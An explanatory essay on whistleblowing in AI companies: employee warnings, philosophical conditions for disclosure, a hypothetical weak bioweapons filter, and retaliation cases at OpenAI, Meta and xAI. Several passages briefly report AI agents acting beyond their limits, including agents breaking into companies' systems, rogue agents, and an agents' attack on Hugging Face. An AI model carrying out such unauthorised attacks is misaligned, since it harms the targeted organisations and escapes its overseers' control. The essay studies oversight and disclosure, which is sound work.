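On Friday 11 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman told Fortune that the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. The interview came out the next day, when the heads of the largest developers all commented on slowing AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the times of their statements in US Eastern Time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay at 10 a.m. calling for slower development. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, wrote that "Dario is right".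 Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct.

On Sunday 13 September, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo.

### How far to trust Coxon's warning

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. According to The Next Web, he was also leaving the industry, so he had no signing bonus from a competitor to offset the loss. He could easily have kept some of the shares by waiting eight weeks, which makes it hard to believe that he was insincere. He still held shares in OpenAI, but since he had criticised OpenAI just as publicly, they gave him little reason to exaggerate.

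His evidence was best on what people inside the companies believed. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected his prediction of possible extinction but accepted that, after three years at the two companies, he could describe how people there thought. Marcus also defended him against false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic.

Hubinger's agreement made that description much more credible, because he still worked for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he had little to gain by alarming investors. His agreement is weaker evidence that the danger is real. He had given similar warnings for years, and he and Coxon had worked among many of the same people and ideas, so their judgements were not independent.

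Coxon did not report any wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared what competitive pressure would lead to later. This left regulators with no incident at Anthropic to investigate. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that he also failed to say what anyone should do. That is a little harsh, since he wrote in one post that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

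Another critic, the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, asked whether he could have done more good by raising his concerns inside Anthropic. He probably could not have, because he had been there only four months and had no role in safety decisions, so he was unlikely to change the company's strategy. When he left, Anthropic lost only a minor internal critic and a little work on making models more capable, so nearly all the effect of his resignation came from what he said.

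His audience was more than a hundred times the size of Sharma's, but that is no reason to believe him more. Lichtenberg describes availability cascades, in which people find a claim more plausible just because they keep hearing it, and notes that these can spread true warnings as easily as false ones. The timing also helped him reach more people, because by September many Americans were already angry about data centres, and AI agents had recently broken into real companies' systems.

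### What the timing cannot prove

Coxon's posts may not have caused the chief executives' calls for a slowdown, even though Amodei published his essay within four days after them. If he would otherwise have published it on a random day in a 13-week autumn, the chance of his picking one of those four days was only about 4%. Pure coincidence is therefore unlikely, but the same events may have prompted both Coxon and Amodei to speak.

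*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay gave two main reasons for concern, that AI capable of improving itself might advance faster than companies' ability to control it, and that OpenAI's models had recently carried out cyberattacks. Both had worried people at these companies before Coxon resigned. In July, more than 1,100 employees had signed a letter asking for tools to pace development. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so those discussions had probably begun before Coxon quit.

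The companies also had political reasons to act. Midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their calls were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies being regulated.

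Coxon could still have affected the essay's date or tone. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk rose after his posts and again after the executives' statements. Amodei may have found it easier to publish once people were listening. Dated drafts of the essay would be better evidence than the order of events. If an August draft already proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, for example, Coxon did not cause that proposal, though he may have hastened its publication.

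The executives also offered less than Coxon had suggested. He had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. The clearest commitment was to give independent evaluators access similar to employees', which Altman said OpenAI would match. Such evaluators might notice weak defences against misuse, but Coxon had not asked for that. Commercial plans changed less, and Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

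### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he said he had quit because AI companies were not "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next and expected to fix problems as they appeared. He thought this would fail once AI agents could act on their own.

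He was mainly concerned about loss of control. He asked readers to imagine agents that behaved like ransomware gangs and locked up hospital computers, but he meant agents acting on their own, not criminals using them. The complaint about rushed launches also applies to misuse.

Robinson was more specific than Sharma and better placed than Coxon to judge how carefully a company prepared its launches. He proposed that developers work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several independent protections, so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. He thought new laws alone would not be enough because the problem lay in the companies' culture. An outsider could test part of what he said by asking how many days each of the 12 launches allowed for safety work, and how often OpenAI postponed one.

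OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, which does not answer the complaint about time. In the weeks before the essay, the company had cancelled its latest model over safety problems found in testing, stopped training its most advanced models, and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. The essay therefore cannot have caused these steps. Robinson's objections while he still worked there may have contributed to them, but only OpenAI's internal records could show that.

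## When disclosing confidential information is justified

Coxon and Robinson could explain their resignations without publishing any test results. But an employee who wants to warn people that a particular safeguard fails usually has to reveal something she promised to keep secret. Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, points out that a whistleblower may also harm innocent colleagues, for example if the company cuts jobs after a scandal. Philosophers disagree about when the danger justifies disclosure, and about whether an employee ever has a duty to speak.

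### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George gave the standard answer, with engineers at large corporations in mind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the original wording. An employee may go public about a dangerous product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm,
2. she has told her superiors about her concern, and
3. she got no satisfaction from them and has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

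She has an obligation to go public if, in addition:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong, and
5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

Later versions change these conditions. Novakovic lists documented evidence among the conditions for permission, so under that version an employee without documents may not disclose. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* is more lenient about internal channels, requiring her to use only as many as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. It also accepts good reason to believe that disclosure will probably work at a reasonable cost, where De George required strong evidence.

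### Davis's objections and Kline's defence

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Michael Davis (1996) argues that the standard theory does not fit what we know about real whistleblowers. He raises three objections, using Roger Boisjoly's testimony to the commission on the Challenger disaster as a test case.

The objection from burden is that a duty to prevent harm to strangers normally applies when helping requires little sacrifice, while whistleblowing can require a great deal. Jeff Morris exposed financial planners at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia whose advice had cost elderly customers their savings. The bank fired him, his family left under the financial stress, and he developed post-traumatic stress disorder. *Whistle-blowing and morality* cites the finding that most whistleblowers who get fired lose their homes. If the duty applies only when the sacrifice is reasonable,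 hardly anybody has a duty to blow the whistle.

The objection from missing harm is that whistleblowers often expose wrongs, such as a falsified record, that are not harms in the ordinary sense. When Boisjoly testified, the Challenger crew was already dead. He could correct the official account of why they died, but De George's conditions concern harm that a product will do.

The objection from failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they reveal. If they have a duty to disclose only when they have strong evidence that disclosure will succeed, few famous whistleblowers had that duty.

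Davis argues that the obligation to disclose should "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*). Kenyon's *Repercussions and responsibility* sets out Davis's conditions. An employee must disclose if she knows about the wrong through her work, belongs to the organisation voluntarily, and justifiably and correctly believes that it is acting wrongly and that her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. The theory doesn't require her to use internal channels first, or to have any prospect of preventing harm.

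Kline defends the older view and argues that the three objections rest on misunderstandings of it, or on misreadings of cases such as Challenger and the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. The objection from failure looks weak against De George's original wording. He required strong evidence of success only for an obligation to blow the whistle, so a whistleblower who fails may still have acted permissibly. In reply to the objection from burden, many people would accept that ruining one's life for strangers goes beyond duty, a possibility Boot (2022) also raises in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*. The objection from missing harm is harder to answer. A defender can say that an accurate record protects the next crew, but then almost any falsehood counts as a serious harm.

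Kline's main objection to Davis is that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though disclosure can damage a company's reputation and cause its workers to lose their jobs. The public has very good reason to accept those losses if disclosure prevents deaths, but little reason if it only gives an employee a clear conscience. Kline seems right about this, but Davis better explains why a particular engineer should take the risk when hundreds of other people could.

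Kenyon objects that both theories treat all whistleblowers alike, and proposes correcting both by making the duty stronger for people who are more secure. A senior scientist with savings and three job offers would have a stronger duty to speak out than a contractor whose visa depends on the job. This seems a sensible answer to the problem of burden.

### Reporting as part of the job

De George and Davis both consider an individual deciding whether to blow the whistle. Ceva and Bocchiola (2018), in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, argue that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. In their view, it is a duty when it is part of an organisation's regular practices of public accountability.

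If Ceva and Bocchiola's account applies to an AI company, an engineer who notices a failing safeguard and says nothing has neglected part of her job, much like an accountant who ignores a missing payment. She has this duty even if she can't show that somebody will be hurt. The company also has to give her a way to report the failure. But their main examples, Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, disclosed government secrets, and a private company is less clearly accountable to the public than a government.

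*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* criticises a related account by Ceva and Ferretti. It argues that disclosure should remain a last resort, and that people lower in a hierarchy have less power to resist bad practices and so less responsibility for them. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) suggest applying the duty view to routine reports inside an organisation and the last-resort view once those reports have failed.

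### A failing filter, a week before launch

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company maintains a filter that should block requests for help with biological weapons. In the latest test, it missed 45 of 150 such requests. The launch is in seven days, but the board does not meet for three weeks. Her manager says other safeguards will catch what the filter misses. The company's draft safety report calls the filter "robust" and cites her work.

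| | Internal reporting first? | Proof | Likelihood of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| De George: permission | Yes, up to the board | No documents needed | Not a condition |
| De George: obligation | Yes, up to the board | Documents that would convince an impartial observer | Strong evidence needed |
| Davis: obligation | Not a condition | Beliefs must be justified and true | Not a condition |

De George's first condition is hard to apply here because he wrote of harm that "will be done". A weak filter leads to deaths only if someone with the skill and intent to build a weapon uses the model. Suppose the weakness adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. That averages out to ten deaths, although the attack would almost certainly not happen. A small chance of such a large harm should count as serious, because otherwise nobody could justifiably warn about biological weapons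 until after an attack.

Read strictly, De George would require her to report internally and wait for the board meeting, two weeks after the launch. TU Delft's version is more sensible. She can email the directors and ask for an answer within two days, and if they don't reply, she has done what the time allows. Morris spent five years pressing the bank and its regulator before he went to the media, but she has only a week. Davis would not require her to try the company first, which seems too permissive when one email might stop the launch. Ceva and Bocchiola's account suggests that she should have reported the result the day she saw it, as a normal part of her work.

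The theories differ more sharply on proof. Her 30% figure covers only one filter, and her manager may be right about the other safeguards. She could ask a colleague to run the 45 missed requests through the whole system. If the model refuses 40 of them, only 5 of the 150 requests (about 3%) get a harmful answer. If it refuses only 5, then 40 of the 150 (27%) do. An impartial observer would react very differently to these two results, yet De George would let her go public without knowing which one is correct. This is too permissive, because a false alarm could delay a safe product and make people less likely to believe the next warning. Davis's theory is too strict, because her duty depends on whether the company is actually doing something seriously wrong. If the other safeguards work well, it may not be, and then she has no duty to disclose, however reasonable her belief was, so she can't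 be certain in advance that she has the duty he describes.

Suppose the company will almost certainly launch no matter what the engineer says. De George would then find no obligation to go public, because she would be unlikely to prevent the harm. Davis might still find one, because the company is using her work to reassure customers about a filter she knows is weak. Resigning would not end her contribution, since the company would still have the filter and her test results. An accountant at the company who came across the results would probably have no duty under Davis's theory, because the accountant's work has little to do with the filter. De George would judge the accountant and the engineer alike if they had the same evidence and the same chance of preventing the harm.

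### When a warning could help an attacker

Publicizing a weak filter can create an information hazard, a risk that spreading true information will help someone cause harm. A news story about a dangerous fuel tank mostly helps drivers, but one about a weak filter can also help the people the filter is supposed to stop.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let H be the expected harm if the company launches with the weak filter and no outsider knows about it. Going public has a probability q of making the company fix the filter before launch, which, for simplicity, removes the harm. If the company launches anyway, publicity multiplies the expected harm by k, because more people will try to get past the filter. Going public reduces the expected harm only if

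(1 − q) × k × H < H, or q > 1 − 1/k

The engineer needs a better than one-in-three chance of success if publicity would raise the harm by half (k = 1.5), and a better than two-in-three chance if it would triple the harm (k = 3). A confidential report to someone who can keep a secret leaves k close to 1, so even a small chance of success is enough.

De George held that whistleblowers need good reason to expect success before they are obliged to go public, but not before they are permitted to. They should need it for permission too when the disclosure would reveal a weakness that attackers could exploit. Davis's theory also has a problem with such cases, because it could require a disclosure that makes an attack more likely. He could avoid most of this problem by letting a confidential report to an authority that acts for the public satisfy the requirement.

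In a related argument about state secrets, the political theorist Rahul Sagar says that the government should decide what stays secret because a leaker cannot know all the consequences of a leak. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, answer that this standard is too demanding, since people make every uncertain choice with incomplete information. That is a good answer in general, but the engineer can easily foresee the main danger of publishing her results and should plan her disclosure with it in mind.

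**Recipient.** Boot distinguishes reports inside the organisation, to a supervisory authority and to the public through the media, and thinks the last raises the most ethical questions. Ceva and Mokrosinska (2022) argue in *Failing Institutions, Whistle-Blowing, and the Role of the News Media* that journalists have no special claim to receive disclosures. Whether they are the best recipient depends on the circumstances. They rarely are the best recipient for test results about biological weapons, because few newsrooms have the expertise to judge such results or the means to store them safely.

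A government institute that tests AI models can judge the results but may have no power to stop a launch, and a regulator may have that power but lack the expertise. The engineer could give the institute her full results and tell the regulator that the institute has them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* is meant to help policymakers design a central office that would receive and investigate such tips, so that she wouldn't have to coordinate two agencies in a week. Bommasani and colleagues note that a clear reporting process can also help keep disclosed information from being used to compromise security. Her legal protection also depends partly on whom she tells, so she should talk to a lawyer before she sends anything.

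**Technical detail.** *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a future treaty could allow employees to give inspectors high-level descriptions of possible violations and information that would help an investigation, but not to transfer models, data or code outside a secure system. Kumar and Santoro say that a disclosure should be as informative as possible "for a given audience", which is a good reason to vary the amount of detail by audience.

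The institute needs the test requests and the logs, but the public needs to know only that the company planned to launch even though an important safeguard had done badly in the company's tests. A public statement should leave out the requests that got past the filter and the topics on which it is weakest. It should also leave out the failure rate, because an attacker who knows that the filter fails 30% of the time can expect to get past it after about three attempts.

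A company can easily deny a vague public warning, but an outside expert who has seen the evidence can confirm that the concern is sound without repeating the details. The confirmation is much stronger if the expert has run a separate test, since someone who only reads the engineer's slides will repeat any mistake in them. Kumar and Santoro require that the whistleblower not reveal anything she knows to be false or lacks adequate evidence for. An outside check helps her meet the evidence requirement, because she may be wrong without knowing it.

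**Timing.** Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell the maker privately and publish after a deadline, commonly 90 days. This works because the product is already in use and the maker needs time to repair it. The public cannot use the engineer's model before launch, so a warning gives attackers nothing to exploit yet, but the warning becomes dangerous if the company launches anyway. After launch, she should keep the details private until the company has fixed the filter. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can fix the filter for every user at once. It cannot do this for an open-weight model, so a warning has to come before release to do much good.

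The engineer could have the missed requests retested on Monday, send the result to her manager and the head of safety that evening, and write to the directors on Tuesday. If nobody has given her a convincing answer by Thursday, she would be justified in giving the full results to the institute. A public statement is much harder to justify, even if the institute can't stop the launch, unless she has good reason to think that publicity will stop it.

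### Sophie Zhang and Frances Haugen

Two former Facebook employees chose very different kinds of disclosure. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist there from 2018 to 2020, was concerned about misuse of a social network rather than an AI system. She found politicians and governments using fake engagement to look popular or to harass their opponents. Facebook let one user run many Pages, and in Honduras an administrator of the president's page used this loophole to run hundreds of others made to look like ordinary people. The company took almost a year to remove the network after she reported it, and more than a year to remove a similar one linked to Azerbaijan's ruling party.

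Facebook dismissed her in September 2020, citing poor performance. On her last day she posted a long memo for her colleagues. She had not planned for it to be published, but BuzzFeed News soon published parts of it. She had turned down a severance payment of about $64,000 that would have restricted what she could say. In April 2021 she told her story in The Guardian.

Facebook said it fundamentally disagreed with Zhang's account of its priorities and that it had taken down more than 100 networks of coordinated fake activity. Its response deserves some weight because Zhang knew how long her own cases had waited but may not have known about every case that investigators put ahead of them. Facebook eventually removed the Honduran and Azerbaijani networks, so the dispute was mainly about speed and priorities.

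Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on civic misinformation, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left Facebook in 2021. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal and to US authorities, and testified before the Senate that October. She was mostly concerned about the effects of Facebook's own design choices, including on teenagers' mental health, but some of the documents dealt with misuse, such as human traffickers using the platform.

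Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained of a coordinated effort to use leaked documents selectively to paint a false picture of the company. The best example in his favour is an internal slide that said Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook pointed out that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. If, hypothetically, 40% of girls had them, a third of that group would be about 13% of all girls. Facebook added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

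These were fair corrections, and the early coverage could easily have left readers with too high a number. But Facebook's own researchers had written the misleading slide. The company could also have addressed the complaint of selectivity by publishing the rest of the research, but it released only a small part. Facebook also objected that Haugen had not worked on many of the subjects she testified about. That is a good reason to be careful with her interpretations, but it does not change the contents of the documents.

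Zhang's case fits De George's conditions more closely than Haugen's. Zhang had reported the networks for years, including to senior managers, and she knew the evidence firsthand. Haugen relied more on documents showing that other employees had already warned the company. Her evidence was easier for outsiders to check and covered far more subjects, which helps explain why it got more attention. Releasing so many pages also carries more risk, because it is hard to anticipate every harmful use of them. Zhang's disclosure described a specific loophole, but governments were already exploiting it and Facebook had long known about it, so making it public added less risk.

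Haugen may well have influenced the final versions of the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, since she testified to legislators in Brussels and London while they were still working on the texts. AIWI credits her testimony with directly shaping both laws, which is too strong if it means that she prompted them. The European Commission proposed its law in December 2020 and the British government published a draft bill in May 2021, both before her documents appeared.

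### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages from Meta, Facebook's parent company, setting out for staff and contractors what its AI chatbots were allowed to say. The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, had earlier worked with Haugen's documents at The Wall Street Journal. Reuters did not say who had supplied the document, and AIWI counts the case as an anonymous disclosure by an insider.

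The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, although they prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The main concern was therefore harm that the company itself permitted rather than misuse by someone else. Other passages did concern misuse, such as those that let a chatbot help a user argue that one race is less intelligent than another.

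Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said that the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, so the company can't easily dismiss the passages as one employee's mistake, although a few bad examples can slip into a document of that length. Meta could fairly have pointed out that only the chat records, not the document, could show how often its chatbots did what the rules allowed.

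Publishing the rules carried little risk of helping anyone misuse the chatbots. The rules showed what Meta permitted but gave no way around a safeguard, and Meta could change what it permitted by rewriting them and retraining its chatbots. Reuters could therefore quote the document at length, although it could not responsibly have done the same with the engineer's test requests. Meta also confirmed that the text was authentic, so readers did not have to trust the anonymous source.

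Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day and asked Meta for drafts of the rules and the names of those responsible. Within two weeks, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies to warn them about harm to children. At the end of August, Meta said that it would train its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them, and would temporarily limit the characters that teenagers could talk to. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. By then, families had sued other chatbot developers over teenagers' suicides, so the commission might have acted without the leak. But the leak probably did lead Meta to remove the passages, since the company removed them only after Reuters had asked about them.

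## Retaliation, contracts and legal protection

Reuters never named the person who supplied Meta's chatbot rules. An engineer who reports a failing filter may find it harder to stay anonymous, because few colleagues will have seen the test results. If her company identifies her, it may dismiss her, sue her or threaten to take away shares she has already earned. Before she decides whom to tell, she needs to know how likely this is and what legal protection she would have.

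### How often whistleblowers suffer for it

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, a March 2026 paper by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, covers 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and by the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common.

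At least 17 of the 30 people who spoke up suffered retaliation. The evidence is unclear for up to three more, so the rate is between 57% and 67%. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). At least four people received death threats. Speaking up damaged the careers of 43–57%, made little or no difference to the careers of 23–40%, and helped those of 17–30%.

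Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Only four people (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it.

These figures describe famous whistleblowers, who may not be typical. Suppose employers retaliate against 200 of every 1,000 whistleblowers, and a case has a 10% chance of becoming famous if the employer retaliates but a 2% chance otherwise. The famous cases would then include 20 people who suffered retaliation and 16 who did not. A researcher who studied only those 36 would find a retaliation rate of 56%, almost three times the true rate of 20%.

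The lists also leave out people whose warnings achieved nothing, which could bias the figure the other way. If an employer intimidates someone into dropping a complaint, the case does not become famous. The sample of 30 is also so small that, even if it were perfectly representative, 17 cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

The shift from internal to external reports is better supported. Beri and Baker note that a 2019 study by Wim Vandekerckhove and Arron Phillips, which did not depend on famous cases, found the same pattern. However, that study used records from a British advice line, which people have little reason to call if their managers fix the problem straight away. An employee can safely conclude that she may eventually take a concern outside the company if her managers ignore it. She therefore has good reason to learn what her contract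 and the law allow before she makes her first report, because that report may already put her name on record.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can also put pressure on people who have already left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. They also had to keep the agreement secret. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

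OpenAI could also pressure former employees who kept valuable equity by limiting their ability to sell it. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so former employees could normally sell only when the company arranged a sale, and its documents allowed it to exclude people.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement when he left in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he thought the company was "fairly close" to building artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, and was not ready for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks. Misuse was not his main worry, but the agreement would have silenced a fraud investigator just as effectively.

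The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox that May. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. This may well be true, but OpenAI would not have needed to carry out the threat if it got nearly everyone to sign. Sam Altman said that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. He may not have read them closely, but he was responsible for knowing what they said.

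Within days, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where it bound both sides. AIWI cites an online estimate that the agreements had bound more than 500 people, of whom only five had publicly confirmed their release. This count is a poor guide to how many people OpenAI released, because most people who are free to criticise a former employer have no reason to announce it.

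US law already limits such contracts. A company may not stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged such reports, partly by requiring staff to get the company's consent before speaking to regulators. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Federal trade secrets law also gives immunity to someone who confidentially passes a trade secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Neither rule gives much help to an employee who knows only that a filter works badly, if the filter is lawful.

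### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed the "right to warn" letter, published on 4 June 2024. The risks they listed included manipulation and misinformation as well as loss of control. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
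2. Companies would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Companies would let staff raise such concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

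The fourth principle is the most demanding. A company could reasonably worry that an employee would decide too quickly that the other processes had failed. The signatories partly answered this objection by accepting that staff should use an adequate anonymous process before going public, once one existed. They did not say who would judge whether the process was adequate.

OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous hotline. The hotline covers part of the second principle, but the company runs it, so it is not an independent organisation.

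Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group had offered few details. In the accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo made only one specific allegation, that according to some employees Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. The newsletter added that the signatories would probably answer that their agreements forbade them to say more. Outsiders could not tell whether the group had little to reveal or was not free to reveal it. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that they did not trust the company to tolerate even a general letter.

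### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. She had opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode", which Altman announced three months before her dismissal, and her concerns about child exploitation were partly about misuse. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that OpenAI dismissed her, after a leave of absence, over an allegation that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

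A company has good reason to give an unrelated ground for dismissal whether or not it is retaliating, so outsiders can learn very little from the stated reason alone. The timing helps only slightly, because someone whose job is product policy will usually have objected to something in the previous three months. OpenAI also has good reasons not to publish its evidence, such as the privacy of the man who complained.

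Internal records could help distinguish between the two explanations by showing whether the complaint against her came before her objection, whether the people who dismissed her knew about that objection, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other executives over similar complaints. An employee can normally force a company to hand over such records only by suing it. No lawsuit by Beiermeister has become public, so the dispute has not moved closer to being settled since February.

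Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the uncertainty is itself a warning to her colleagues. They are right that even a fair dismissal can frighten people. OpenAI could reduce that fear by letting an outside lawyer review the file and report whether the evidence supported the decision, without naming the man involved.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

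Devin Kim, an engineer, joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and later led its research tools. xAI dismissed him on 15 September 2025, and he sued in a California court on 9 June 2026.

*Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that Kim warned in January 2025 that Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July, it says, he proposed stronger tests for biological risk and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. Kim says that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless" and was unconcerned when Kim raised the example of anthrax. By Kim's account, Ba dismissed him in a meeting where Ba made several accusations and then withdrew them, days before Kim was due to present his safety work to the company's leaders.

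That presentation was about Grok's political and racial bias, not weapons. A jury could therefore decide that Ba punished Kim for his work on bias, or that Ba dismissed him for an ordinary reason. The accusations that Ba allegedly withdrew could be Kim's best evidence, because an employer with a genuine reason for a dismissal can normally state it without later withdrawing it.

Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that xAI and its owner, SpaceX, did not immediately comment. No ruling or detailed public reply from the companies has emerged since, so the public has heard only Kim's side. One likely witness, xAI's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks, runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that made Kim its president shortly before he sued. Hendrycks may be telling the truth about what Kim told him, but the companies' lawyers will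 bring up this connection.

Kim relies mainly on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. He therefore has to explain how a weak safeguard could violate the law. He argues that Grok would give weapons information to users whom xAI knew, or had reason to know, intended violence. xAI could answer that it did not know this about any particular user. But Kim only has to prove that he had reasonable grounds to believe xAI had broken the law or would, not that it actually did.

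If he can show that, California law helps him considerably. Since 2024, it has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, and Kim's July warnings fall within that period. xAI would then have to give a legitimate reason for dismissing him. If Kim then shows that his warnings contributed to the decision, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

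### When sharing information was the job

Companies can also cite a breach of confidentiality when they dismiss someone, and safety staff are especially exposed because their work often involves outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. The three were concerned with keeping advanced AI open to monitoring, which has more to do with control than misuse. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies, and the three wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

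CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had investigated thoroughly and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI did not say what the three researchers had shared, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was. A researcher who works with outside evaluators can protect herself by getting written approval for each type of document she may share.

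An earlier case at OpenAI bears more directly on misuse because it concerned security, and anyone who steals a model can also remove its safeguards. Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner had written a memo saying that OpenAI's security was too weak, and he shared it with the board after a serious security incident. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi recounts Aschenbrenner's claim that the company reprimanded him for going to the board and then searched for a reason to dismiss him, but stresses that this is one side of the story. OpenAI said that raising those concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

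### Working out who the source is

Companies that want to find an anonymous source can start by checking who had access to the information. Suppose a news story about an AI company with 2,000 employees draws on a test report that 40 people opened and a chat channel with 100 members. If access to the two were unrelated, about two people would have had both. If the story also included a detail from a meeting of 12 people, probably only one person would have had access to all three.

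People on the same team read many of the same documents, so eight misuse testers might fit all the clues to a source's identity. This gives the source some cover, but it also puts seven innocent colleagues under suspicion.

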